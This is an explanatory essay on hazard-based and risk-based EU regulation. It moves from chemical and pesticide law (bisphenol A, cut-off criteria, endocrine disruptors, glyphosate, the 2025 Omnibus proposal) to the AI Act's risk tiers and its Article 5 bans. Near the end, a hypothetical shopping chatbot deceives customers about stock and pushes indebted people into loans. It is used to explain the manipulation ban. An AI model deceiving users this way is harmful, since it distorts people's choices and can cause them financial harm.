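# Hazard-based and risk-based regulation in the EU, and the AI Act's prohibited practices

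## Hazard, exposure and risk: two ways to decide what to ban

Hazard-based and risk-based regulation are two ways of deciding what the law should forbid. Under a hazard-based rule, authorities restrict a substance, product or activity because of its intrinsic capacity to cause harm. Under a risk-based rule, they first estimate how likely and how serious the harm would be in actual use, and intervene only if the estimated risk is too high. The European Union uses both approaches, often within a single law. Most of the argument about the distinction has concerned chemicals, but the same terms can help classify the bans in the AI Act of 2024. Article 5 of that Act bans certain uses of artificial intelligence outright, while other parts allow AI systems on the market under conditions.

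### From hazard to risk

A hazard is the intrinsic capacity of a substance, system or activity to cause harm. Exposure is how much, how often and under what conditions people or the environment come into contact with the hazard. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, as Article 3(2) of the AI Act also defines it. *Hazard vs. Risk*, an infographic from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), gives the example that a shark in the sea is a hazard, while swimming with it is a risk.

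*The role of hazard- and risk-based approaches in ensuring food safety* (Barlow, Boobis and colleagues, 2015) sets out the four steps of a chemical risk assessment. Assessors first identify the hazard, meaning the kind of harm the substance can do. They then characterise it, where possible by working out how the harm grows with the dose. Next they estimate exposure. Finally, they combine these results to describe how probable the harm is for a given population in given conditions. The first two steps make up a hazard assessment, so every risk assessment includes one. Supporters of hazard-based and risk-based regulation disagree about whether an authority may act on those two steps alone or must complete all four.

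### A worked example

Take an invented substance that turns up in food. Its acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can swallow every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk to health, is 0.01 mg per kg of body weight. For someone who weighs 60 kg the limit is

0.01 mg/kg × 60 kg = 0.6 mg a day.

Suppose this person takes in 0.006 mg a day, which is 1% of the limit. Under a risk-based rule, the authority allows the substance.

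Now suppose that authorities have classified the substance as a carcinogen and that the law bans all carcinogens. This hazard-based rule would ban the substance even if intake were a thousandth of what it is, because intake plays no part in the decision.

Risk-based rules are sometimes stricter than hazard-based ones, though. If the substance were not a carcinogen and people were taking in 0.9 mg a day, 50% above the limit, a risk-based authority would intervene, but a ban on carcinogens would not apply.

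The example also assumes that a safe dose exists. Without one, there is no acceptable daily intake to calculate 1% of. Much of the case for hazard-based rules depends on the possibility that no safe dose exists.

### Exposure judged in advance

Hardly any law ignores exposure altogether. The European Commission's *Fitness Check of the most relevant chemicals legislation (excluding REACH)* (2019), a review of more than 40 laws other than the EU's main chemicals regulation, avoids the term "hazard-based" for this reason. It contrasts "specific risk assessment" with "generic risk considerations". In the first, assessors study exposure case by case. In the second, legislators consider exposure once, in general terms, before passing a law that attaches an automatic consequence to a hazardous property.

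The Commission gives cosmetics as an example of hazard-based regulation. EU law bans from cosmetics any substance classified as carcinogenic, mutagenic or toxic for reproduction, subject to strict derogations (legal exceptions allowed under stated conditions). People put cosmetics on their skin, so legislators could assume exposure. According to the Commission, legislators typically take this approach where use spreads a substance widely, where exposure is hard to control, or where vulnerable groups such as children are exposed.

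A typical hazard rule therefore includes a judgement about exposure, which the authority cannot reopen for a single product. PAN UK, a campaign group that favours hazard rules, concedes in its briefing *Hazard vs. Risk-Based Approaches to Protecting Health and Environment from Pesticides* (2021) that every real system falls somewhere on a spectrum between hazard-based and risk-based regulation. Pesticides exist to kill living things, so a law that eliminated every hazard would leave very few synthetic ones on the market.

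### The 2011 symposium

In 2011 the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* ran a symposium on an article by Ragnar Lofstedt, director of the King's Centre for Risk Management in London, who wanted European regulators to rely on risk assessment. *The Risk Versus Hazard Debate* (Chakraborty 2012) records his argument at an Oxford panel that October. Lofstedt said that a hazard classification is only the first component of a risk analysis, so a regulator who stops there ignores real-world information about how likely harm is, and could justify banning petrol, cars and even computers. He also said that governments switch between the two approaches when it suits them politically. Risk assessment, he argued, makes regulators weigh the evidence and often estimate the probability of each outcome.

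The complaint about politics is weaker than the others because it is an objection to inconsistency, and a government can choose a risk assessment for convenience as easily as a ban.

One of Lofstedt's two case studies was bisphenol A, an ingredient of some hard plastics. The EU banned it from plastic baby bottles in 2011, when EFSA's tolerable daily intake was 50 micrograms per kg of body weight. A tolerable daily intake is the equivalent of an acceptable daily intake for substances that are not deliberately added to food. *Comment on Risk versus Hazard* (2011), a sympathetic contribution to the symposium, describes the case studies as showing how the hazard-based approach had "sealed the fate" of two important chemicals.

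*Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2026), a position paper by the campaign group ChemSec, reports that EFSA has since cut the limit in Lofstedt's example by a factor of 10 in 2015 and by a further factor of 20,000 in 2023, when its experts concluded that current exposure put consumers of all ages at risk. ChemSec sees this as decades lost. But the cuts damage Lofstedt's example more than his argument, since the danger was found by assessing risk. They do show that a risk-based rule is only as good as its current limit. If the limit in the worked example had fallen by the same factor of 200,000, an intake of 1% of the old limit would be 2,000 times the new one.

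Lofstedt's critics in the symposium included Mikael Karlsson, Ethel Forsberg and Dan Jørgensen. In a reply also titled *Comment on Risk versus Hazard* (2011), Forsberg argued that regulators use one method rather than choosing between two. Within it they balance scientific facts and political ambition, with science weighing more in some decisions and policy in others. That fits the four steps well, because toxicology can fill in each step but can't determine after which one a legislature should act.

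In *How Chemicals Are Regulated in the European Union*, Jørgensen (2011), who sat on the European Parliament's environment committee, argued that Lofstedt had not taken enough account of uncertainty. Jørgensen's point was that uncertainty is normal in chemical analysis, so it is not always possible to calculate risks exactly. The later history of bisphenol A illustrates this well.

### The case for hazard rules

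Much of the case rests on how little anyone knows about exposure. ChemSec argues that assessing a risk properly would require estimating contact with the chemical over its whole life, from the factory worker through the consumer to the waste plant, and that authorities do not even know where all hazardous chemicals are used. The European Commission's *Findings of the Fitness Check of the most relevant chemicals legislation* (2019) largely supports this. It found that industry and public authorities may not be aware of every use of a chemical with many applications, and that little information exists on the total volumes that reach the environment. People are also exposed to many chemicals at once, and the combination can be more harmful than any one of them.

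Exposure is also hard to control. PAN UK cites the "hierarchy of control", a ranking of safeguards used in occupational safety. Removing the hazard comes first, and protective equipment comes last because it depends on people wearing it.

Dave Bench, then chief scientist of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gave the standard reply at the Oxford panel: regulators can leave the hazard as it is and reduce the risk by controlling exposure, even when they don't fully understand the hazard. He is plainly right about some settings. Even ChemSec accepts that specific assessment might be useful in a sealed-off environment where all the routes of exposure are known. The argument from exposure is therefore strong for a chemical in millions of household products but weak for one that never leaves a closed plant, so it supports hazard rules only for certain uses.

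A second argument is that some substances have no safe dose. ChemSec says this of cancer-causing substances and hormone-disrupting chemicals. If so, regulators have no threshold to compare exposure with. The Commission reasons that when a safe threshold is difficult or impossible to identify, most specific assessments would find a risk that needs managing anyway, so legislators may as well act on the hazard.

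But even when there is no safe dose, some doses are worse than others. A tiny dose may carry a tiny probability of harm, and a society that accepts such probabilities elsewhere needs a further reason to refuse this one. Scientists also have to establish whether a safe dose exists for each kind of substance, and they still disagree about hormone disruptors.

Another argument for hazard-based regulation is that it is faster, because regulators need only decide whether a substance has the listed property. Companies can also see a ban coming and start looking for alternatives. PAN UK, a campaign group, contrasts this with the United States, where it says a full pesticide evaluation can take 10 to 15 years and a typical risk assessment contains around fifty assumptions. The bisphenol A case suggests that Europe can have similar problems.

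The weak point of a hazard-based rule is that somebody has to establish the hazardous property first. The Commission reported in 2019 that national authorities had limited capacity to prepare the dossiers behind EU-wide hazard classifications, and that some people it consulted worried about the pace. A hazard rule is quick to apply once lawmakers have agreed what counts as the hazard and the classification exists, but neither is guaranteed.

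### The case against them

The oldest objection is that hazard rules ignore dose. *The Hazard of Forgetting about Risk* (2011), another contribution to the symposium, gives the example of table salt, which has known intrinsic hazards but poses virtually no risk in the way people use it. Nobody proposes to ban salt, because legislators choose which properties and uses a hazard rule covers. Lofstedt's examples of petrol and computers are effective against a pure hazard rule, but no one has enacted one. A more modest version of the objection still holds, because however carefully legislators draw the category, it will include some uses in which exposure is negligible, and people will lose those uses for no gain in safety.

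Another complaint is that a regulator who acts on hazard alone never gets to compare the danger of a food with its benefits for nutrition or food security. Barlow and colleagues make this point in their report on a workshop of ILSI Europe, a research institute with industry backing. Few people would want regulators to refuse a cancer drug because it is toxic. The Commission kept medicines out of its review because regulators assess them differently, by weighing health benefits against side effects.

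PAN UK responds that weighing benefits lets economic interests, which the applicant company itself estimates, compete with scientific evidence. This is a fair concern about who supplies the estimate, but a less convincing reason never to consider benefits. Many hazard rules contain derogations, which suggests that legislators don't find it fully convincing either.

Finally, a ban may push users towards something worse. Bench warned at the Oxford panel that avoiding one risk can expose people to others, and wanted research into such trade-offs before regulators used hazard criteria to take products off the market. Risk-based bans can have the same effect, since users look for a substitute whatever the reason for the ban. One remedy is to assess similar chemicals as a group, so that companies do not replace a banned substance with a similar one that regulators ban a few years later. The Commission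 saw considerable gains in this but admitted that nobody has settled how to define the groups.

ChemSec goes further and says there is "not one single example" of the EU acting too early or too forcefully on harmful chemicals, though Lofstedt believed he had found two. The claim is hard to test because nobody can observe what harm, if any, a chemical would have done had it stayed on the market.

### The precautionary principle

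Defenders of hazard rules often appeal to the precautionary principle, a principle of environmental policy in the EU treaties. It permits authorities to act while scientists are still uncertain about a risk. In EU food law, as Barlow and colleagues quote it, authorities may take provisional measures while they wait for better evidence if an assessment of the available information has identified possible harm to health but uncertainty persists.

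In the Commission's account, scientists first judge whether the uncertainty is greater than chemical risk assessment normally involves and whether it could conceal a significant harm. Officials then decide what to do, with options ranging from doing nothing, to gathering more data, to imposing a ban. Their decision must be proportionate and open to review as new data come in.

The precautionary principle does not require a hazard rule. The principle is for cases in which the science is unsettled, whereas a ban on known carcinogens applies when the science has established that a substance causes cancer. Precautionary measures are also provisional, while a hazard rule stays in force until the legislature changes it. The Commission states that measures based on generic risk considerations are preventive action, not applications of the precautionary principle. But it classes the 2011 ban on bisphenol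 A in baby bottles, which Lofstedt uses as an example of hazard thinking, as precautionary.

Hazard-based regulation and the precautionary principle overlap in practice. A legislature may write hazard-based rules out of caution, and the Commission acknowledges that the principle shaped the design of several chemicals laws, including the pesticides regulation. But a legislature could be just as cautious by keeping risk assessment and setting very low limits.

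### Three questions for any ban

Since most real rules are mixtures, the label "hazard-based" settles less than the answers to three questions.

1. What fact triggers the ban? In the worked example it is either the classification as a carcinogen or an intake above 0.6 mg a day.
2. Can low exposure or good safeguards lift it? Under the hazard-based rule an intake of 1% of the limit changes nothing. Under the risk-based rule it decides the matter.
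3. Can need or benefit lift it? The answer doesn't follow from the previous one. A simple intake limit leaves benefits out just as completely as a ban on carcinogens does, while US pesticide law, which PAN UK treats as the model of a risk-based system, tells the regulator to count the economic and social benefits of a pesticide as well as its costs. A hazard-based ban can also make room for need, if the legislature adds a derogation for it.

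## The pesticide cut-off criteria and the dispute over endocrine disruptors

EU pesticide law contains some of Europe's best-known hazard-based bans, although most of it relies on risk assessment. The current law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2009), which replaced Directive 91/414 of 1991. Before a company can sell a pesticide, the European Commission must approve its active substance, the ingredient that acts on the pest, after a vote by the member states. National authorities must then authorise each product that contains the substance. For example, glyphosate is an active substance, and the weedkiller Roundup is a product.

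Under the 1991 directive, approval of an active substance depended on a risk assessment. The 2009 regulation kept that assessment but added a list of disqualifying properties, known as cut-off criteria. Nicolas de Sadeleer (2021), in *Glyphosate as an active substance authorized under EU pesticide regulations*, calls this a shift from a risk-based to a hazard-based approach. Legislators also broadened the legal basis from agricultural policy alone to agricultural policy, health protection and the internal market.

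### The cut-off criteria

The cut-offs are in Annex II of the regulation. Those for cancer, genetic mutations and harm to reproduction use the EU's general classification of chemicals. Category 1A covers substances known to cause the effect in humans, category 1B covers those that experts presume to cause it, mostly because of animal studies, and category 2 covers those they suspect of causing it. Only categories 1A and 1B trigger these cut-offs, so a pesticide in category 2 for cancer can still be approved.

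The other cut-offs cover endocrine disruptors, which cause adverse effects by altering the hormone system, and substances that persist in the environment. Some cut-offs have exceptions.

| Property | Exception for negligible exposure | Derogation for serious danger to plant health |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagen, category 1A or 1B | No | No |
| Carcinogen, category 1A or 1B | Yes | Only for 1B with a safe threshold |
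| Toxic for reproduction, category 1A or 1B | Yes | Only for 1B |
| Endocrine disruptor | Yes | Yes |
| Persistent organic pollutant | No | No |
| Persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic | No | No |
| Very persistent and very bioaccumulative | No | No |

The criteria for persistent substances are numerical. A substance is very persistent if, for example, half of it is still in the soil after 180 days. It is very bioaccumulative if its concentration in aquatic species can exceed 5,000 times the concentration in the water. A substance that meets both criteria cannot get approval, even if nobody has shown that it is toxic. Legislators treated the potential for exposure as a hazard in itself, presumably because nobody can retrieve such a substance once it has spread. If the substance is also toxic, the limits are lower, at 120 days in soil and a factor of 2,000.

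Most of the work of approving a pesticide is still risk assessment, which a substance must undergo in full even if it passes every cut-off. Where assessors set an acceptable daily intake, they must include a safety margin of at least 100. If the highest dose that causes no harm in animals is 1 mg per kg of body weight a day, the limit for people can be at most 0.01 mg per kg a day. Assessors also set limits for the workers who spray the product, predict how much will reach groundwater, and check that honeybee colonies would either have negligible exposure or suffer no unacceptable effects.

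### How exposure and need come back in

The cut-offs for mutagens and the persistent substances apply regardless of how likely the hazard is to cause actual harm. De Sadeleer describes the cut-offs in general this way, but a company can avoid the ban on carcinogens, substances toxic to reproduction and endocrine disruptors by showing that human exposure is negligible under realistic conditions of use. The product must be for use in closed systems or in other conditions that exclude contact with people, and residues in food must stay below a default limit, normally 0.01 mg per kg.

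That default limit doesn't depend on how toxic the substance is. The exception depends on whether people come into contact with the substance at all, regardless of whether the amount they swallow would hurt them. It is much narrower than ordinary risk assessment, under which regulators can approve a substance that people eat every day.

A substance approved under this exception also becomes a "candidate for substitution", so national authorities must compare products containing it with the alternatives. They can refuse a product if an alternative has a significantly lower risk, works about as well, and has no significant economic or practical disadvantages for the user.

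Article 4(7) also allows exceptions to some of the bans. The Commission can approve a substance for up to five years if farmers need it to control a serious danger to plant health that no other available means, including non-chemical methods, can contain. Users must keep exposure to a minimum, and countries that authorise products containing the substance must draw up a plan to phase them out. This exception does not cover mutagens, persistent substances or the most clearly established carcinogens and reproductive toxicants.

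Article 53 lets a member state authorise a pesticide in an emergency, for up to 120 days and for limited and controlled use, when no other reasonable means can contain a danger. It does not distinguish between the cut-offs, so it does not expressly exclude even a substance with a property for which the approval rules allow no exception. Several countries used Article 53 to let farmers sow sugar beet seeds treated with neonicotinoids, insecticides that the Commission had banned outdoors because of the risk to bees. In January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case from Belgium, that member states could not do this where an EU regulation had expressly banned the treated seeds.

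### A refused substance: mancozeb

Mancozeb is a fungicide that farmers used widely on potatoes, tomatoes and vines. It was approved in the EU under the old directive, and its makers applied to renew that approval. In 2019 the risk assessment committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which advises on hazard classifications, concluded that mancozeb belonged in category 1B for reproductive toxicity. EFSA, which reviews the evidence on active substances, found that mancozeb also met the criteria for an endocrine disruptor in humans.

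Either finding was enough to meet a cut-off criterion. The exception for negligible exposure could hardly apply, because farmers spray the fungicide over open fields rather than using it in a closed system. In December 2020 the Commission refused to renew the approval, and member states had to withdraw the products by July 2021.

But mancozeb had also failed the risk assessment. EFSA estimated that, under the uses the companies had proposed, exposure other than through food would exceed the safety limits. The Commission cited this finding alongside the two hazards. Mancozeb therefore shows how the cut-offs work, but it is poor evidence that they remove pesticides that a risk assessment would have allowed.

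This is also why "hazard-based" is a poor description of EU pesticide law as a whole, although it fits the ban on mutagens well. De Sadeleer, who uses the term, notes that few substances had so far been regulated in relation to their hazard. A cut-off changes the outcome only when a substance has the listed property, fits no exception and would otherwise have passed the risk assessment.

The number of refusals may still understate the effect of the cut-offs, because a company that expects its substance to fail has little reason to apply, and nobody records how often companies decide not to.

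### Endocrine disruptors: the missing definition

In 2009 the legislators banned endocrine disruptors without saying how to identify them. They gave the Commission until 14 December 2013 to present draft scientific criteria. In the meantime, authorities had to treat any substance in category 2 for both cancer and reproductive toxicity as an endocrine disruptor. They could also do so for substances in category 2 for reproductive toxicity that damaged the hormone-producing organs. These interim rules were crude because a substance could meet the first one without affecting hormones.

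The Commission missed the deadline. Sweden took it to court for missing a similar one under the EU law on biocides, which are products such as disinfectants and household insecticides. The Commission argued that it first had to assess the economic and other impacts of the possible criteria. In December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled for Sweden in case T-521/14. It held that the deadline was clear, that an impact assessment did not excuse missing it, and that the Commission had to set the criteria on scientific grounds, without regard to economic considerations. De Sadeleer cites the judgment for a broader principle, that the Commission may not upset the balance the legislature has struck.

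That principle became important in June 2016, when the Commission finally presented its drafts. It proposed criteria and also wanted to change the exception for endocrine disruptors in pesticides from "negligible exposure" to "negligible risk".

Suppose that an invented fungicide disrupts hormones and leaves 0.05 mg per kg on apples, five times the default limit. It fails the test of negligible exposure. Now suppose that assessors believe a safe dose exists and set the acceptable daily intake at 0.05 mg per kg of body weight. A person who weighs 60 kg could then take in

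0.05 mg/kg × 60 kg = 3 mg a day.

Half a kilo of these apples contains 0.025 mg of the fungicide, less than 1% of that limit. Under a test of negligible risk, regulators might well approve it. The one-word change would have turned a narrow exception into something close to an ordinary risk assessment.

The Commission relied on a 2013 opinion in which EFSA's scientific committee concluded that assessors could assess endocrine disruptors like most other substances of concern, for risk as well as hazard. The proposal therefore depended on the unsettled question of whether endocrine disruptors have safe doses. If they don't, or if studies miss effects at low doses or at sensitive stages such as pregnancy, the 3 mg in the example is falsely reassuring.

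Critics in the European Parliament, several governments and environmental groups also had a legal objection. The regulation allows the Commission to update the annexes in line with scientific knowledge, but they argued that replacing the exposure test with a risk test was a political decision for the legislature. This seems the stronger objection, because although EFSA's opinion supported the claim that a risk assessment was possible, the legislators had chosen in 2009 to ban these substances unless exposure was negligible.

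The Commission did not get its change to the exception and went ahead with the criteria alone. The 2017 draft exempted some pesticides designed to attack the hormone systems of pests such as insects. Parliament blocked the proposal that October, as EUbusiness reported in *MEPs put brake on pesticides plan* (2017). Members objected that the Commission had no power to create such an exemption, and the Commission dropped the exemption.

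### The criteria of 2018

The final criteria are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/605* (2018), which has applied since 10 November 2018. A pesticide substance counts as an endocrine disruptor for humans if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It causes an adverse effect in an intact organism or its offspring, such as impaired growth or reproduction.
2. It alters the function of the hormone system.
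3. The adverse effect is a consequence of that alteration.

A company can still rebut the finding with evidence that the effect is not relevant to humans. The definitions come from the World Health Organization, and EFSA had endorsed them in the same 2013 opinion that the Commission used to argue for risk assessment.

The third condition is the hardest to establish. Suppose that rats on a high dose lose a lot of weight and then become infertile. If the infertility is just a by-product of general poisoning, it does not count. Assessors weigh all the relevant evidence and ask whether a link between the hormonal effect and the harm is biologically plausible. They do not need to prove every step of that link, and animal evidence can be enough.

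The Endocrine Society, an international association of hormone researchers, objected that the drafts required too much proof. Pesticide makers, by contrast, wanted the criteria to include potency, meaning how small a dose is enough to cause the effect, so that authorities could disregard weak disruptors. De Sadeleer writes that the Commission did include potency and so turned the hazard criterion into a risk criterion, but the adopted text does not support this. It requires assessors to consider whether a study used excessive doses, but it sets no minimum potency and does not require them to consider how much of the substance people will encounter. It also leaves the exception for negligible exposure unchanged.

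The legislators' original design remained in place after nearly five years of delay. The definition is a hazard test, and exposure matters only when a company invokes the exception.

### Glyphosate and disagreement about the hazard

Even when experts agree on how to define a hazardous property, they can disagree about whether a substance has it. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Later that year EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. ECHA's committee decided in 2017, and again in 2022, that the evidence did not justify classifying it as a carcinogen.

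ECHA's classification, like IARC's, is a judgement about hazard, so the common explanation that this dispute arose because IARC assesses hazard while EU agencies assess risk is incomplete. The bodies also used different evidence and weighed it differently. IARC relied on publicly available studies, including some of complete weedkillers, while the EU agencies also used unpublished company studies and concentrated on the active substance.

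Classifying glyphosate in category 1B would have triggered the cut-off, and as a weedkiller used in open fields, it would have been unlikely to qualify for the exception for negligible exposure. Because it was not classified in that category, it went through the ordinary risk assessment. The Commission renewed its approval for five years in 2017 and for another ten in 2023.

### The Food and Feed Safety Omnibus

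In December 2025 the Commission proposed changing the pesticides regulation as part of the Food and Feed Safety Omnibus, a package that would amend ten EU laws. The first approval of an active substance now normally lasts up to 10 years and a renewal up to 15. *X Marks The Spot* (Thin, 2026) reports how Martin Dermine, director of the campaign group PAN Europe, described the proposal. Most active substances would get unlimited approval, and countries could cite economic reasons when seeking derogations for substances banned as hazardous, such as endocrine disruptors. Farmers could keep using a banned pesticide for up to three years if it had no alternative. The current maximum is 18 months, with six months for sales and another year to use up stocks.

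According to PAN Europe's *EU Commission retreats from worst plan*, an earlier draft that leaked in November 2025 would have gone further by allowing unlimited approval for up to 90% of approved substances, including glyphosate.

None of these changes would remove a cut-off. But approvals without a time limit would affect how the cut-offs work in practice, because authorities often discover a hazard when a company applies for renewal, as they did with mancozeb. The Commission could still review an approval at any time, as it can now, but without a renewal date, a company would have to defend its substance against new evidence only if the authorities decided to reopen the file.

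The change to derogations is more direct. Article 4(7) currently allows a derogation only when no other means can contain a serious danger to plant health. If economic reasons also counted, the hazard would still trigger the ban, but more kinds of need could justify a derogation.

The Commission's case is mainly about cost and workload. In the Commission's *2025 Annual Progress Report on Simplification, Implementation and Enforcement* (2025), the health commissioner said that the package would make farmers and the food industry more competitive and reduce the burden of authorisations without compromising safety. Supporters of unlimited approvals also point to EFSA's backlog. Routine renewals take up experts' time, and if many reveal nothing new, that time might be better spent on substances that raise concerns.

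In September 2026, 573 researchers, doctors and other experts pointed out a weakness in the backlog argument in an open letter to Parliament. According to Økologisk Nu's *573 researchers and experts warn* (2026), they cited a written reply in which EFSA said that a modest increase in its resources could speed up the work significantly. If so, the EU could reduce the backlog without giving up regular reviews. The signatories wanted Parliament to pause until there had been an independent assessment of the effects on health, the environment and administration, but did not ask for a particular outcome. They also complained that most of the experts at Parliament's hearing on 2 September had ties to the agricultural industry. Wintermantel and colleagues (2026), in *EU Omnibus Proposal Increases Pesticide Risks*, argue that the proposal could significantly weaken environmental risk assessment. Their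 criticism concerns the risk-based part of the law, which decides most cases.

On 30 September 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a more cautious position. The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026) reports that the Council would reserve approvals with no time limit for low-risk substances. Other substances would normally be approved for 15 years at first and 25 years on renewal. In return, according to Økologisk Nu, EFSA would continuously review new studies and monitoring data, and authorities would treat substances in category 2 for cancer, mutations or reproductive toxicity more cautiously.

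The Council would also tighten the rules on imports. For particularly hazardous substances that the EU no longer allows, it backs lowering the residue limit in food, after an impact assessment, to "technical zero", in effect the lowest level that laboratories can reliably measure. It would do the same for substances whose use poses unacceptable risks to honeybees or groundwater, so either a hazard or a risk could lead to the same limit.

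In *EU Member States back weakening of pesticide safety* (2026), the campaign group PAN Europe objects to the longer approvals, broader derogations and longer grace periods. Members of the European Parliament have tabled nearly 1,500 amendments, by The Good Lobby's (2026) count, and the Parliament's two lead negotiators want to go further than the Commission, according to Thin. Members have also debated a three-year grace period in every case, according to foodwatch's *EU opens the door to forever pesticides*.

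The Council had hoped for a deal with Parliament by the end of 2026, but Sandin (2026) reports in *Bekämpningsmedel på obestämd tid* that members struggled to agree on a compromise. On 23 November, 52 learned societies and medical organisations from 16 countries called for an independent evaluation. Boursorama's *Pesticides* (2026) reported the next day that Parliament had postponed its vote until 2027. The existing approval periods and derogations remain in force until Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

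## What the AI Act bans and what it only regulates

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, mostly regulates what people may do with a system, whereas pesticide law governs whether companies may sell a substance at all. The same software can therefore be legal in one setting and illegal in another.

### Four tiers of risk

The legislators describe the whole scheme as risk-based. In recital 26, part of the Act's preamble, they call for rules that match the intensity and scope of the risks AI systems can create. They present the bans as one part of that approach, next to the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of transparency. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out four tiers:

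1. Unacceptable risk: Article 5 bans these practices outright.
2. High risk: companies may market these systems if they meet the Act's requirements.
3. Transparency risk: companies must, for example, tell people that they are talking to a chatbot.
4. Minimal or no risk: companies can follow voluntary codes of conduct if they wish.

The legislators sorted uses into these tiers in advance, and the Act has no formula for deriving a tier from the probability and severity of harm. In the terms of the Commission's chemicals review, this is a generic risk consideration.

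The Commission also writes in the guidelines that the banned practices violate fundamental rights and EU values "by their inherent nature", which sounds like hazard-based regulation, but it tells authorities to apply Article 5 case by case. These are compatible if the legislators have already judged the practice and an authority only has to decide whether a given case is an example of it. That describes some of the bans well, but for others the authority must also estimate the harm.

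### How the high-risk tier works

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows two routes into the high-risk tier. The first covers an AI system that is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do. The second is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes software that sorts job applicants' CVs.

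Under Article 6(3), a listed system is exempt from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task or preparing material for a human assessment. A program that only converts CVs into a standard format could qualify. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, so a program that ranks applicants could not qualify. This exclusion is a fixed rule within the risk-based tier. It applies even if the provider, the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name, shows that the risk is low.

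Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. In 2025, the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty. According to the law firm Cooley, Parliament and the Council kept the duty but simplified the procedure. Without registration, authorities would have had little way of knowing which companies had exempted themselves.

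For systems that remain high-risk, Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider has to:

1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
2. estimate those risks for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse;
3. reconsider them in the light of data collected once the system is on the market;
4. adopt measures until the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.

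This resembles a chemical risk assessment, except that a toxicologist can compare someone's intake with an acceptable daily intake in milligrams, while the Act gives no equivalent number for discrimination in hiring. The provider must set its own metrics and probability thresholds before testing.

The Commission can add uses to Annex III, or remove them, without new legislation. It has to consider how widely people use the system, how severe and reversible the harm is, whether people can opt out and how likely the benefits are. It can't change Article 5 this way, so Parliament and the Council had to amend the Act itself when the EU wanted to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

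### Dates and fines

The same amending law, adopted in the summer of 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems because, according to Cooley, the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready.

| Rules | Apply from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
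| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 | €15 million or 3% |

The higher of the two figures is the ceiling, except for smaller companies, for which it is the lower. For a large company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is

7% × €2 billion = €140 million

for a banned practice, and €60 million for breaching a high-risk duty. Authorities have been able to impose fines for the original bans only since August 2025, six months after the bans began to apply.

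The postponement of the high-risk duties makes the boundaries of Article 5 more important than lawmakers intended. Until December 2027, a company whose system falls just outside a ban will usually not have to meet those duties, although it must still comply with data protection and other laws.

### The eight original bans

The table puts the three questions from the discussion of chemicals to each ban.

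| Article 5(1) | What triggers the ban | Low exposure or safeguards? | Need or benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to | Yes, if they make such harm unlikely | No |
| (b) Exploiting vulnerability | Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation, with the same distortion and harm | Yes, if they make such harm unlikely | No |
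| (c) Social scoring | A score based on behaviour or personality that leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | Only by preventing that treatment | No general exception |
| (d) Crime prediction | Predicting that a person will offend from profiling or personality traits alone | No, but support for a human assessment based on verifiable facts falls outside the ban | No |
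| (e) Scraping of faces | Building or expanding a facial recognition database by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | No | No |
| (f) Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Not under the Act's text | Yes, for medical or safety reasons |
| (g) Biometric categorisation | Using people's biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | No | Only some labelling and filtering of data |
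| (h) Live facial recognition | Real-time remote identification for law enforcement in public spaces | Safeguards are necessary but not sufficient | Yes, for three purposes |

These entries ban particular practices, not a technology as such. The Danish regulator, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, describes the bans in its general guidance, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, as covering specific situations in which someone uses an otherwise lawful AI system for a banned practice. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the bans do not apply to an intelligence service acting solely for national security.

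### Bans that require likely harm

The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability come closest to risk assessment, because an authority must find that the system caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. The terms "reasonably likely" and "significant" refer to probability and severity, which together make up the Act's definition of risk.

Suppose a shopping chatbot understates how many kettles are left in stock, and a customer buys one a day early. The technique is deceptive, but the harm is probably too small for the ban to apply. The ban could apply if the chatbot used the same deception to push people with heavy debts into loans they can't repay, because the likely harm is greater. The company doesn't have to intend to distort people's behaviour, because the Act covers systems with either the objective or the effect of doing so.

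The European Commission interprets the ban as excluding manipulative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm. This protects ordinary advertising, but it also means that an authority may have to predict psychological or financial harm before it can act. A ban on deceptive techniques regardless of harm would have been easier to enforce, but it would also have covered a lot of trivial dishonesty.

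### Bans that depend on use or setting

The AI Act bans social scoring because of how people are treated as a result of their scores. If a landlord rejects a tenant because of a score based on traffic fines and social media posts, the rejection has little to do with the context the data came from. The case is different when a bank refuses a loan because the applicant repeatedly failed to repay earlier ones, provided the refusal is proportionate. Credit scoring of individuals is normally regulated as a high-risk use rather than banned. Authorities must judge whether the treatment is disproportionate, but they don't have to estimate how probable the harm is.

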